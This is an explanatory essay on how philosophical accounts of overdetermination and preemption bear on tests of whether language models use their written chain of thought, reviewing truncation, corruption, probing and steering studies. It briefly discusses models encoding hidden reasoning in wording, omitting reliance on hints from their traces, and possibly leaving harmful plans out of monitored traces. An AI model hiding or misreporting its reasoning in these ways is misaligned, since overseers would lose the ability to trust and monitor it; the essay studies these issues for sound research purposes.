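# Overdetermination and preemption in counterfactual tests of whether language models use their written reasoning

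## Tests that edit a model's reasoning, and the causes they can miss

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. Developers use this by having the model work through a problem in writing before it answers. The text between the question and the final answer is called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Models often answer more accurately with a trace. People also read traces to learn how a model reached its answer, and one proposal for overseeing capable models is to monitor their traces. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, note that such monitoring can be no better than the link between the written reasoning and the computation behind the answer.

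The answer may depend only weakly on the written reasoning. The network takes in the question as well as the trace, and for each token its layers do a good deal of computation that isn't written out. A silent route is computation inside the network that can reach the answer without relying on the written reasoning. If a silent route alone determines the answer, the trace doesn't contribute to it, however sensible the trace looks.

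### Editing the trace

Researchers usually test whether a model's answer depends on its trace by changing the trace, having the model answer again, and comparing the two answers. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes several such tests. In one of its sample questions, 30% of a fictional population own at least one television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must work out what percentage of the whole population has at least four. In the trace, the model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and gets 7.2%.

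Researchers can edit such a trace in several ways. They can truncate it after some sentence and ask for the answer immediately. They can corrupt it by inserting an error, such as changing the 24% to 20%. In Lanham and colleagues' version, the model then writes the remaining steps itself. Researchers can also delete a single step and keep the others, or paraphrase the trace, which changes its wording but keeps its content.

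A changed answer suggests that the model was relying on the text. When the answer does not change, the usual inference from this null result is that the model did not use the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues drew this inference for truncation. Where further steps no longer alter the answer, they wrote, "it stands to reason that the produced reasoning is post-hoc", meaning that the model wrote it when the conclusion was already inevitable. They also warned that none of their tests could show conclusively that a trace is faithful. That warning addresses the risk of trusting a trace too much, but not the risk of dismissing a trace that the model used.

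Recent papers still make this inference. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced whole traces with ellipses. In 18 of 20 model-dataset pairs, the answer flipped at most 20% of the time, which the paper treats as direct evidence that the models mostly form their answers before they write. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) deletes one earlier sentence from the trace, has the model rewrite a later sentence, and checks whether that sentence changes. The paper presents the results as the "true direct causal dependencies" between steps.

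Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane observe that when an edit does not change the answer, the information may still have travelled inside the network. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which relies on deletion, concedes that a model with redundant pathways "would appear decorative even if it genuinely reasons". Yet the same passage calls a changed answer a necessary condition for faithfulness. These claims conflict, because if a model can genuinely reason by several routes and still give the same answer after a deletion, genuine reasoning does not require a changed answer.

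### Use, need and truthfulness

Much of the trouble with these tests comes from merging three questions: whether the model used a step in this run, whether it could have reached the same answer without it, and whether the step truthfully describes how the model got its answer.

A step is used if it was an actual cause of the answer in this run, even if the model could have reached the same answer without it. A step is necessary if removing or altering it changes the answer when everything else is left to run. A trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

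A trace can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the model writes out 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and copies its answer from that line, although it could have multiplied two such small numbers without writing anything. The model uses the line but doesn't need it. The model might also hide information in its punctuation or choice of words, which Lanham and colleagues call encoded reasoning. The text would then be necessary, because the model would lose its answer if the text were deleted, but a human reading it would learn nothing true about the process. A trace can also be truthful but unused, if the model multiplies silently and afterwards writes down the same multiplication. Lanham and colleagues allow for this case when they say that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

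An edit can directly answer only the question of need. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its trace from whether a wrong trace constrains what the model goes on to write. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses a proof to argue that if someone replaces the trace with text that takes nothing from it, any transformer (the type of network behind most language models) falls back to an accuracy ceiling that depends on the task, regardless of its training. This result concerns accuracy over a whole class of problems, so it leaves open whether the written steps contributed to the answer on a particular question that the model could have answered with or without them.

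Truthfulness requires yet another kind of evidence, because editing a trace cannot test an influence that never appears in it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mention their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. If a trace omits the hint, deleting its sentences one by one would not reveal the hint's influence.

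### Causes that make no difference

The inference from a null result relies on an idea about cause and effect that David Hume stated in 1748: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Courts use the same idea, known as the but-for test, to decide who is liable for an injury. They ask whether the injury would have occurred but for the act. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence, and it holds when the effect would not have occurred without the candidate cause.

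Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, made the idea precise. An event *e* would have occurred without an event *c* if *e* occurs in the possible situations that lack *c* but otherwise differ as little as possible from what actually happened. These situations normally have the same past, and *c* is removed by a small local break in the ordinary course of events. Editing a trace comes close to this in practice, because the researcher changes the trace at one point and leaves the question and the network as they were.

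Lewis took Hume's sentence as a definition of causal dependence, but not of causation. For him, if one actual event depends on another in this way, the second caused the first. "But I reject the converse", he wrote, because an event can be a cause even if the effect would have happened without it. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, draws a similar conclusion about the formal version of the but-for test. The causes the test identifies are hard to dispute, but it "does not recognise enough causes".

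In one version of the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks strike it at the same moment. Either rock would have been enough to shatter it. If only one child had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so the shattering depends on neither throw. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes operate at once and each is enough to produce the effect by itself.

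If Suzy's rock instead arrives first, it shatters the bottle, and Billy's rock passes through the space where the bottle stood. Suzy's throw alone caused the shattering, but the shattering still does not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. This is preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. Philosophers call this case late preemption because Billy's rock is on course to break the bottle until the moment Suzy's rock breaks it.

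In early preemption, the actual cause cuts off the backup before the outcome occurs. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) retells an example from Hitchcock (2007). An assassin poisons a drink, and the victim drinks it and dies. A backup assassin would have poisoned the drink if the first had not. The victim would have died either way, but the first assassin's poison caused the death. Lanham and colleagues describe post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that comes after the conclusion is already guaranteed. The assassin story shows that such a guarantee is weak evidence that the reasoning played no part in producing the conclusion, because a backup can guarantee an outcome that something else produces.

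Lewis handled early preemption by tracing causation through chains of dependence. Once the first assassin's poison is in the glass and the backup has stood down, the death depends on that poison, and the poison's presence depends on the first assassin. These two links connect the assassin to the death, although the death does not depend on the assassin directly. This method fails for late preemption, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. If the middle link is Suzy's rock in mid-flight, that link depends on her throw, but the shattering does not depend on it, because Billy's rock is still coming.

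Philosophers firmly agree that the preempting cause is a cause, but they disagree more about overdetermination. Lewis set it aside as a test case, saying that he lacked "firm naive opinions" about it. Hitchcock reports that many other authors count it as a case of causation without dependence. Their view is attractive in Dyrkolbotn's example, where two people each give a man a lethal dose of poison and both seem to be causes of his death. Someone who denies this has to say that he died of poisoning but that neither poisoner's act caused his death. One could instead say that the two doses together were the cause, since removing both would have saved him, and that each was only part of it. Even on that view, a null result doesn't show that a reasoning step was idle, because the step may have been part of the cause of the answer.

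Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, extended causal dependence to chancy events. On his account, *e* depends on *c* if, without *c*, the chance of *e* would have been smaller by a large factor. A drop from 88% to 3% would qualify, as would one from 1% to 0.1%. This is a reason for tests on traces to compare how often an answer appears over many samples, rather than comparing single answers.

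Comparing rates does not solve the problem of backups. Lewis imagines two redundant systems for producing the same effect, a reliable one that is running and an unreliable one that is off. Someone throws a switch that turns the reliable system off and the unreliable one on, and by luck the unreliable one works. Throwing the switch caused the effect even though it made the effect less likely. A written calculation could displace a silent one in the same way. If a model would get a sum right silently nine times in ten but instead copies its answer from a less reliable written sum, deleting the written sum may raise the rate of correct answers, even when the written sum produced the correct answer being tested. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* has the model choose the most probable token every time, which rules out sampling noise as the explanation for a difference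 but leaves any backup in place.

### A toy model with three versions

Structural equations make these cases easy to compare. They state how each variable in a causal model gets its value from others, so one can calculate the result of an intervention. In the simplest models, each variable is 1 if something happens and 0 if it does not. Halpern and Hitchcock liken the equals sign to an assignment in a computer program, in which the right-hand side determines the left and never the reverse. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value, leaving every other equation unchanged, and recalculating the other variables.

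Let T stand for the written route, S for the silent route and Y for the answer. T is 1 when the trace contains reasoning that leads to the answer the model gave in the actual run, and S is 1 when the silent route produces that answer. Y is 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 when it gives any other. In the actual run, T and Y are both 1. Removing the reasoning means setting T to 0.

In the idle-text version, Y = S, so the trace does not appear in the equation for the answer. If the silent route also produced the text, Lewis would call the text an epiphenomenon, meaning an effect of the real cause that does not itself help cause the answer. The text's origin does not affect the test, because the intervention sets the text regardless of what produced it.

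In the overdetermination version, Y = T or S, so Y is 1 if at least one of T and S is 1. Halpern and Hitchcock use this equation for a forest fire where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough to start the fire.

In the preemption version, Y = T or B. B is a silent backup process that runs only if it is ready (R = 1) and the written route fails, so B = R and not T. In the actual run, the backup is ready and the written route works, so B = 0. Halpern and Hitchcock model the poisoning story the same way, with the first assassin as T. The late version of the rock-throwing story also fits, because Billy's rock hits the bottle only if he throws it and Suzy's rock has not hit. The equations therefore cover both early and late preemption but leave out the timing that distinguishes them.

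| Version | Equations | Actual run | After removing T | Does Y change? | Was T a cause of Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle text | Y = S | T = 1, S = 1, Y = 1 | T = 0, S = 1, Y = 1 | No | No |
| Overdetermination | Y = T or S | T = 1, S = 1, Y = 1 | T = 0, S = 1, Y = 1 | No | Yes |
| Preemption | Y = T or B; B = R and not T | T = 1, R = 1, B = 0, Y = 1 | T = 0, R = 1, B = 1, Y = 1 | No | Yes |

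A test that removes the trace records only whether Y changes, and it gives the same null result for every version. That result rules out a model in which Y = T and the written route is the only one. It therefore shows that the model did not need the trace in this run, but not whether the model used it.

Other interventions would distinguish the versions. Switching off S changes the answer if the text plays no causal role, but not under overdetermination, where T is still enough to produce it. Under preemption, removing T while holding B at 0, its value in the actual run, changes the answer. The Halpern-Pearl definition of actual cause develops this last kind of test. But S, R and B are inside the network, so someone who edits only the text can't control them directly.

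Text edits can still provide evidence against the idle-text version. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* also replaced the models' traces with incorrect ones. On a task called Anachronisms, removing the trace seldom changed the answer, while a wrong trace changed it more than half the time for every model. If Y equalled S, no trace could change the answer. The paper reasonably treats the two findings as answers to separate questions, whether the answer comes before the trace and whether later text can override it. However, the second finding shows that the text can affect the answer, so an unchanged answer after removal is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use the trace.

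A test can also measure whether the written steps are sufficient for the answer, rather than necessary. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines a trace's sufficiency as the probability that it yields the right answer when it replaces an alternative trace that led to a wrong one. This probability is defined only if at least one alternative trace leads to a wrong answer. In the three versions above, none does, because the silent route or the backup produces the same answer whatever the trace contains. The measure is therefore undefined in the same cases where removing the steps is uninformative.

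Recording an effect in finer detail can reveal causes that these tests miss, but it can also count trivial influences as causes. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered slightly later and in a different pattern. If we count that as a different shattering, the actual one did depend on her throw. For a language model, a tester can record the probability of each possible answer instead of only the chosen answer, and removing a step may well shift the probabilities even if the choice stays the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis did not accept the general policy for ordinary events because, if a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects when and how he dies and would become a cause of his death. An edit can similarly shift a model's probabilities for reasons that have little to do with the reasoning in the step. A tester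 then has to choose a threshold below which shifts don't count, and the test again misses causes with small marginal effects.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies the same philosophy to experiments that switch off parts of a network, and describes how overdetermination could arise among continuous quantities. Suppose two neurons are active, and each on its own would push a third close to its maximum. Switching off either one has little effect because the other keeps the third near its maximum, so a search that tests one neuron at a time misses both.

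How often this happens is less clear. Mueller notes that redundancy is common in trained networks and that researchers had already found preemption among the components of language models. When he wrote, no one had yet documented simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, and he expected that several causes of one effect would more often add up, each contributing enough to detect. This is a serious reason not to explain away every null result as overdetermination, but it has less force against preemption, because there the backup contributes nothing until the written route fails.

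## Cutting the reasoning short

Truncation is the simplest way to edit a trace, and researchers still use the procedure and score that Lanham and colleagues described in 2023.

### The 2023 experiment

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human feedback to act as an assistant. They gave it eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences.

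The researchers cut each trace after every sentence, so a four-sentence trace gave five versions, from empty to complete. For each version, they asked the model for the single most likely answer and checked whether it matched the answer that followed the complete trace. They then plotted the match rate against the share of the trace kept, giving a curve that ends at 100%. The score is the area above this curve. It is close to 0 if even an empty trace leads to the same answer, and larger if the final answer appears only late in the trace.

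Suppose that four-sentence traces on some task give match rates of 40% with no sentences, 50% with one, 70% with two, 90% with three and 100% with all four. Joining these points with straight lines gives four segments with average heights of 45%, 60%, 80% and 95%. The mean of these heights is 70%, so the area over the curve is 0.30. Lanham and colleagues calculated a score for each trace length and weighted it by how common that length was. If half the traces had four sentences and the other half had five sentences and a score of 0.20, the task's score would be 0.25.

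| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions on 57 topics) | 0.12 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59 | 63 |
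| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 96 | 96 |

Having a trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA. Accuracy is a poor measure of this influence. On LogiQA, the traces changed many answers but accuracy barely moved, so they must have corrected about as many answers as they made wrong.

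Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, but only by removing the whole trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On a separate set of addition problems, answers changed less often as models grew and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues describe this as larger models producing less faithful reasoning.

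The toy model suggests another explanation, which is that a larger model can do more sums silently, so its silent route reaches the answer more often or its backup is ready more often. Either change lowers the score, even if the larger model relies on its written steps exactly as much as the smaller one. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* retests the size pattern on other model families, and its title suggests a similar doubt about what the score measures.

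### Replacing the trace with filler

Each token in a trace gives the model more computation, which might improve its answers even if the meaning of the words has no effect. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with strings of ellipses of various lengths, up to the length of the longest trace sampled for the question. Accuracy did not rise, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

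That result holds for models of its time. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 but warned against extending it to larger models. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, on competition mathematics problems without allowing any written reasoning. Adding filler text, such as a string of numbers, raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%.

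This matters for tests that replace the trace with filler. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a metric that counts a trace as unfaithful if replacing it with three dots leaves the answer unchanged. Three dots add little computation, but a long string of filler could strengthen a newer model's silent route while removing the written one, which would make a null result more likely.

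### Answers that stop changing early

Later truncation studies use models trained to reason at length. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of the Qwen3 models after every sentence. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the predicted answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The researchers call much of this text redundant and show that stopping early can save 500 tokens per query with a 2% drop in accuracy.

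For someone who wants to save tokens, that is the right conclusion. The title makes a stronger claim, that the later text only explains a decision already made. One of the paper's findings fits poorly with the strongest form of that claim. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the predicted answer briefly changed and then changed back about three times per trace. Datta and colleagues filter out these flips as local instability, but they can't be sampling noise in the answer, because on these tasks the researchers recorded the most probable answer at each cut. If the silent route had fixed the answer from the start and the text had no effect, adding a sentence would not have changed the answer even briefly.

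How early the answer settles also depends on the questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, by asking for their answers partway through the trace. Another language model, the reader, read the partial trace and reported whether the text had reached an answer. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the models could give their final answers well before the reader could find them in the text. The paper calls such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's early answers and the reader's improved at nearly the same rate. GPT-OSS showed a smaller difference between the two sets of questions.

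*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that two small Qwen 2.5 models could seldom give their answers early on grade-school word problems, and that accuracy rose as the steps accumulated. Truncation can therefore detect dependence on the written reasoning where it exists, but the cases where it detects none are hard to interpret.

### What an unchanged answer leaves open

Suppose someone cuts the trace for the television question just before the written multiplication, and the model still answers 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues' score counts this as a match, but the result is consistent with all three versions of the toy model.

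Truncation is especially likely to trigger a backup computation because it removes the remaining steps and makes the model answer at once. Having to answer can itself make the model multiply silently, even if it would otherwise have copied the product from the written line. Boppana and colleagues note that when they force an early answer, the network still runs a few more times before answering, and can combine information from the earlier text during those runs. An early answer therefore shows what the model can produce at that point if asked, which may differ from what it had already worked out.

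Finer scores don't remove the difficulty. *CASE* (2026) still uses the area over the curve to measure dependence on the trace. *LIFT* (2025) records how far the log-probability of the answer drops when a step and everything after it are removed. There is no drop if the model has a backup route that makes the answer just as probable as the written one does. *LIFT* interprets a low score only as a sign that the earlier steps already determine the answer well, which can be true even if the model went on to use the later steps.

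### Reading the answer before the text exists

Researchers can use a probe instead of asking the model for an early answer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on activations at the last token before the trace begins. They used five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four tasks with yes-or-no answers. For each task, they computed the difference between the average activations on questions the model went on to answer "yes" and the average on those it went on to answer "no". The probe scores a new question by how closely the model's activations on it point in the direction of that difference.

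The paper reports the probes' success as AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" question higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | Probe AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Anachronisms (does a sentence mix historical periods?) | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Social Chemistry (is an action acceptable?) | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Sports Understanding (is a sentence about sport plausible?) | 0.808 to 0.961 |
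| Logical Deduction (does a conclusion follow?) | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The probes did worst on Logical Deduction, where the traces generally helped most. The trace raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65.4% to 89.6%.

These results are good evidence that, on three of the tasks, a silent route carries information about the answer before the model writes anything, but they don't show that the text was idle. In the toy model, S equals 1 in the actual run both when the text is idle and when the answer is overdetermined, so detecting S with a probe doesn't distinguish the two cases. A backup route might also leave traces in the activations if it is partly computed before the written route preempts it.

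The same paper's probe and removal tests show that a model's answer can be highly predictable before it writes its reasoning and still depend on that reasoning. On Sports Understanding, the probe for Gemma 2 9B reached 0.956, yet replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed 52% of the answers tested. Perhaps the early activations carry a general sense of plausibility that usually leads the written reasoning to one conclusion but isn't enough to produce the answer alone.

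The opposite mismatch appears on Logical Deduction. For Gemma 2 2B and the two smaller Qwen models, removing the trace changed at most 2% of the answers, although the probes reached only about 0.7. A backup that computes the answer only when the trace is missing would produce this pattern. So would a silent answer in a form that this simple probe can't detect. These results don't show which explanation is correct.

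### Pushing the silent route

Cox and colleagues therefore steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe direction to the activations, pushing correct "yes" answers towards "no" and correct "no" answers towards "yes". As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe direction. The probe direction flipped more answers than the control for every model and task, with the widest gaps in the two largest models. The control also flipped many answers, levelling off near 50%, about the rate expected if a damaged model were guessing.

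An ideal version of this experiment would switch off the silent route while leaving the written text unchanged. Under preemption, that means making the backup unavailable. The toy model gives these predictions.

| Intervention | Idle text | Overdetermination | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the text only | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Switch off the silent route only | Answer changes | Same answer | Same answer |
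| Do both | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes |

Switching off only the silent route would therefore distinguish idle text from the other two structures, but not those two from each other.

In the actual experiment, steering instead began with the first token after the prompt and continued throughout the trace, so it changed the text as well. The experiment therefore belongs in the last row of the table, where every structure predicts a changed answer. In one example, the model without steering wrote a true premise about the footballer Lionel Messi and answered correctly. With steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the wrong answer, which followed from that premise. The paper calls this confabulation. But steering may have changed the answer through the false sentence, in which case the sentence was one of the answer's causes.

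Steering also pushes the model towards the opposite answer, which goes further than switching a route off. Suppose the text and the silent route each add 1 to a total, and the model gives its original answer whenever the total is above 0. Removing either one leaves a total of 1, so the answer is overdetermined. If steering changes the silent route's contribution from 1 to −3, the total becomes −2 and the answer flips, even with the text intact. So the answer can flip under strong steering even if the text was enough to produce it in the ordinary run.

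Cox and colleagues' best evidence that the answer can bypass the written reasoning comes from traces in which the model states true premises and then draws the wrong conclusion from them. In one, the model correctly works out that a sports car is older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepts that the sports car is the newest. The answer changed although the reasoning still supported the old one. But the steering was still on when the model chose its answer, so it may have influenced that choice directly. The paper acknowledges this and suggests turning the steering off before the final-answer phrase. Such cases were also a minority. In a random sample of 200 steered traces, drawn to check the grading, the grading model had put 40 in this group, 47 under confabulation, and 108 in a group with both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

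The steering results do support the claim that a direction present before the trace can influence the answer in these models. They don't show that the direction determined the answer in the unsteered runs, or that the text had no effect on it. The result for the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B on Anachronisms is another reason for caution, because its probe exceeded 0.9 but steering along that direction had almost no more effect than the control.

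### When arithmetic answers appear

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) came closer to the ideal experiment in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using small arithmetic problems. In a typical problem, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model has to find A. In its trace, it writes B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each token position and layer on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others.

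The best probe for Qwen2.5-7B identified A only 17.9% of the time before the trace, but accuracy rose above 97% during it. The intermediate value B, which takes a single addition, was partly available beforehand, with a probe accuracy of 50.5%. Across nine models, the best accuracy for A before the trace ranged from 17.8% to 26.0%. Accuracy typically rose a few tokens before the value appeared in the text, so the models seem to have worked out each value shortly before writing it.

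Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching, copying activations from a run on a different problem into the original run. They kept the written trace fixed and checked whether the model switched to the other problem's answer. Patching activations in the later parts of the trace often made it switch, while patching those in the question had little effect.

If the text were idle and the answer came from a result the model computed while reading the question, patching the question should have changed the answer. It did not, but the same caution applies to this null result, because with "B = 5" still written in the trace, the activations at the question could have been a second sufficient cause. The probes make that unlikely here, since they found little sign of a finished answer at the question. It is also uncertain what the researchers patched in the trace. The activations there reflect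 both the written words and any silent computation at those positions, and Kudo and colleagues concede that they carry mixed information. The experiment shows that the model does the work while writing the trace, but not how much of that work depends on the words.

The two probing studies agree more than their titles suggest. Kudo and colleagues point out that the tasks on which Cox's early probes did well can mostly be answered from factual or common-sense knowledge. They add that his probes also did poorly on Logical Deduction, which requires several steps, as their own arithmetic tasks do.

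### Whether oversight needs only necessity

A defender of truncation can accept all this and still argue that necessity is the right thing to measure. Suppose a monitor reads traces for signs that a model is planning something harmful. If the model could make the plan silently, a clean trace offers little reassurance, even if the model has used every trace it has written so far. Further training, or a reason to hide the plan, might lead it to leave the plan out. A model that has to write to do the task could not leave it out. On this view, a silent route is dangerous whether it was a second cause or an idle backup.

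This is right for deciding how far to rely on monitoring. It is a claim about what the model could do, and an unchanged answer after truncation is direct evidence for such a claim. But "post-hoc" and "performative" describe what happened in a particular run, which an unchanged answer does not settle.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example that shows why both claims matter. A lender refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman, and so never runs the credit check that she would have failed. Her credit matters to someone asking whether she could have got the loan as a man. But someone investigating why the lender refused her needs to know that it was because of her sex, and the finding that the lender would have refused her anyway would badly mislead them. Someone investigating why a model gave a harmful answer is in the same position.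 If the answer came from a false line in the trace, that line belongs in the explanation even if a backup would have led to the same answer.

Even for oversight, truncation measures necessity only roughly. A changed answer shows that the model needed the rest of its trace under that prompt, but the model might not need it under another. Redwood Research found that repeating the problem statement, like adding filler, improved answers given without written reasoning. Measuring the hardest problems a model can solve without a trace is more direct. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve, half the time, problems that would take a human competitor about 3.5 minutes, and that this length had been doubling every nine months. The figure is approximate because the human times are Opus 4.5's own estimates. It measures the capability that matters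 for oversight, but doesn't show which route produced the answer in an ordinary run.

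## Corrupting a number in the reasoning

A tester can put a mistake in the reasoning instead of truncating it, so that a model relying on the altered line gets a wrong answer. Arithmetic suits this test because one wrong number should make everything calculated from it wrong.

### Gao's experiment

Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, ran this test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Each model wrote a trace and answered, and Gao kept the traces that led to correct answers. In each of these, Gao replaced one randomly chosen number with a random number within 3 of the original, deleted everything after it and had the model write the rest again. A model that strictly follows its text should then almost always answer wrongly.

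| Model | Accuracy with a trace | Share of correct answers that survived the edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 base model, shown two worked examples | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The sample size was 100 for each model. If that includes the questions Gao dropped because the model answered them wrongly, the GPT-3.5 figure is based on about 43 traces and could easily be off by 14 percentage points. An error of that size would not explain the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) later used the same method, testing steps by adding small random offsets to their numbers.

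Gao tested whether the answers survived because GPT-4 already had them before it wrote anything. The test used only problems that GPT-4 solved with a trace but got wrong in a single forward pass, meaning one run through the network with no written reasoning. GPT-4 had no correct answer ready for these problems, so an error in the trace should have changed more of its answers, but the share that survived was still 0.65. This counts against the explanation, though the figure is less certain than the 0.68 because Gao doesn't report how many problems were in the group.

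The model more likely corrected the error using the question and the steps before the edit. One of Gao's sample traces calculates 23 − 20. If someone changes the 23, the model may still find the original value earlier in the text. It then has to redo only one subtraction, and it can do so in the rest of the new trace. This is much easier than solving the whole problem at once.

### Repairs that the edit sets off

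A commenter on Gao's post suggested that the model may treat the wrong number as a typo. People do this when they notice an obvious slip and read on as if the right word were there. Gao listed typo correction as a possible explanation but did not identify the mechanism.

A reader who corrects a typo is still reading the sentence, and would have taken the word from the page if it had been right. The mistake makes them look for another source. Similarly, in the preemption version of the toy model, a tester activates the backup by disabling the written route.

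In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model sums of two three-digit numbers, with traces in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the trace runs 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. They changed a digit in the second 511, making it 611, and looked at the next number the model produced. The model followed the altered number in only 21.1% of 256 such traces.

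The usual interpretation is that the model mostly ignored the written 511. Kang and colleagues then repeated the test with the model's attention frozen. Attention sets how much each token draws on each earlier one, and they fixed it to patterns recorded from 20 other sums without errors. The model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. With patterns recorded from traces that contained an error, it did so 14.7% of the time, so freezing attention alone doesn't make the model follow the text.

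In ordinary runs, then, the model seems to take the number from the text, and it attends elsewhere when the number is wrong. Freezing attention comes close to removing T while holding the backup B at 0. But the evidence comes from only one step of an easy task, and most other steps showed the pattern less strongly. Forcing attention patterns from other sums onto the model may also disturb it in ways unrelated to backups.

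Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after an error and read 60 of the continuations. In 44, the model openly corrected the error, and in 2 it carried the error through to its answer. In 6 it slipped in an extra step that made the sum correct. In the other 8 it reasoned with the error but still gave the correct answer. The researchers classify these last 14 continuations as justification of an answer the model already had. They add that this describes what the model did after the edit, and that the original trace may have worked differently.

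*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* ran a much larger test of this kind on Gemma 2 9B. On GSM8K, the model returned to the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5% of cases, corrected it openly in 1.6% and carried it through in 3.9%. The paper concludes that when a model recovers, "the written CoT did not causally determine the output", but Kang's results put this conclusion in doubt. The paper argues that the model cannot work out the answer afresh from the question, because it must continue from the corrupted step. But the question is still part of the model's input, so the model can go back to it while continuing.

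On hard multistep arithmetic, the same model carried the error through to its answer 64.5% of the time. The paper infers that models come to rely on their traces as tasks get harder. But the rate would also rise if the model used its trace on every problem and could repair the error only on easy ones. Adding 1 to a number had nearly the same effect as doubling it, so Gao's choice of small shifts is probably not why so many answers stayed the same.

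*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) instead treats recovery as a strength. It starts the solutions to 100 maths problems with a step containing one subtle error, and takes recovery as a sign of robust self-correction. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) separates faithful recoveries from unfaithful ones and reports evidence that different mechanisms produce them. If so, a single survival rate like Gao's combines the results of at least two processes.

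Silent and open recoveries are difficult to separate in practice. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a language model sorted the recoveries, and the share it labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions.

### When the answer does change

Lanham and colleagues also put mistakes into traces. A language model wrote a wrong version of one sentence, and the model under test then wrote the rest of the trace and answered. They calculated the area over the curve as they had for truncation, but plotted matches against the share of the trace that came before the mistake. AQuA again scored highest, at 0.52, and ARC Easy lowest, at 0.07. All eight tasks scored higher than under truncation.

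Part of the increase may come from regenerating the rest of the trace, which can change the answer even without a mistake. But a wrong sentence, unlike a missing one, also gives the model a reason to answer differently.

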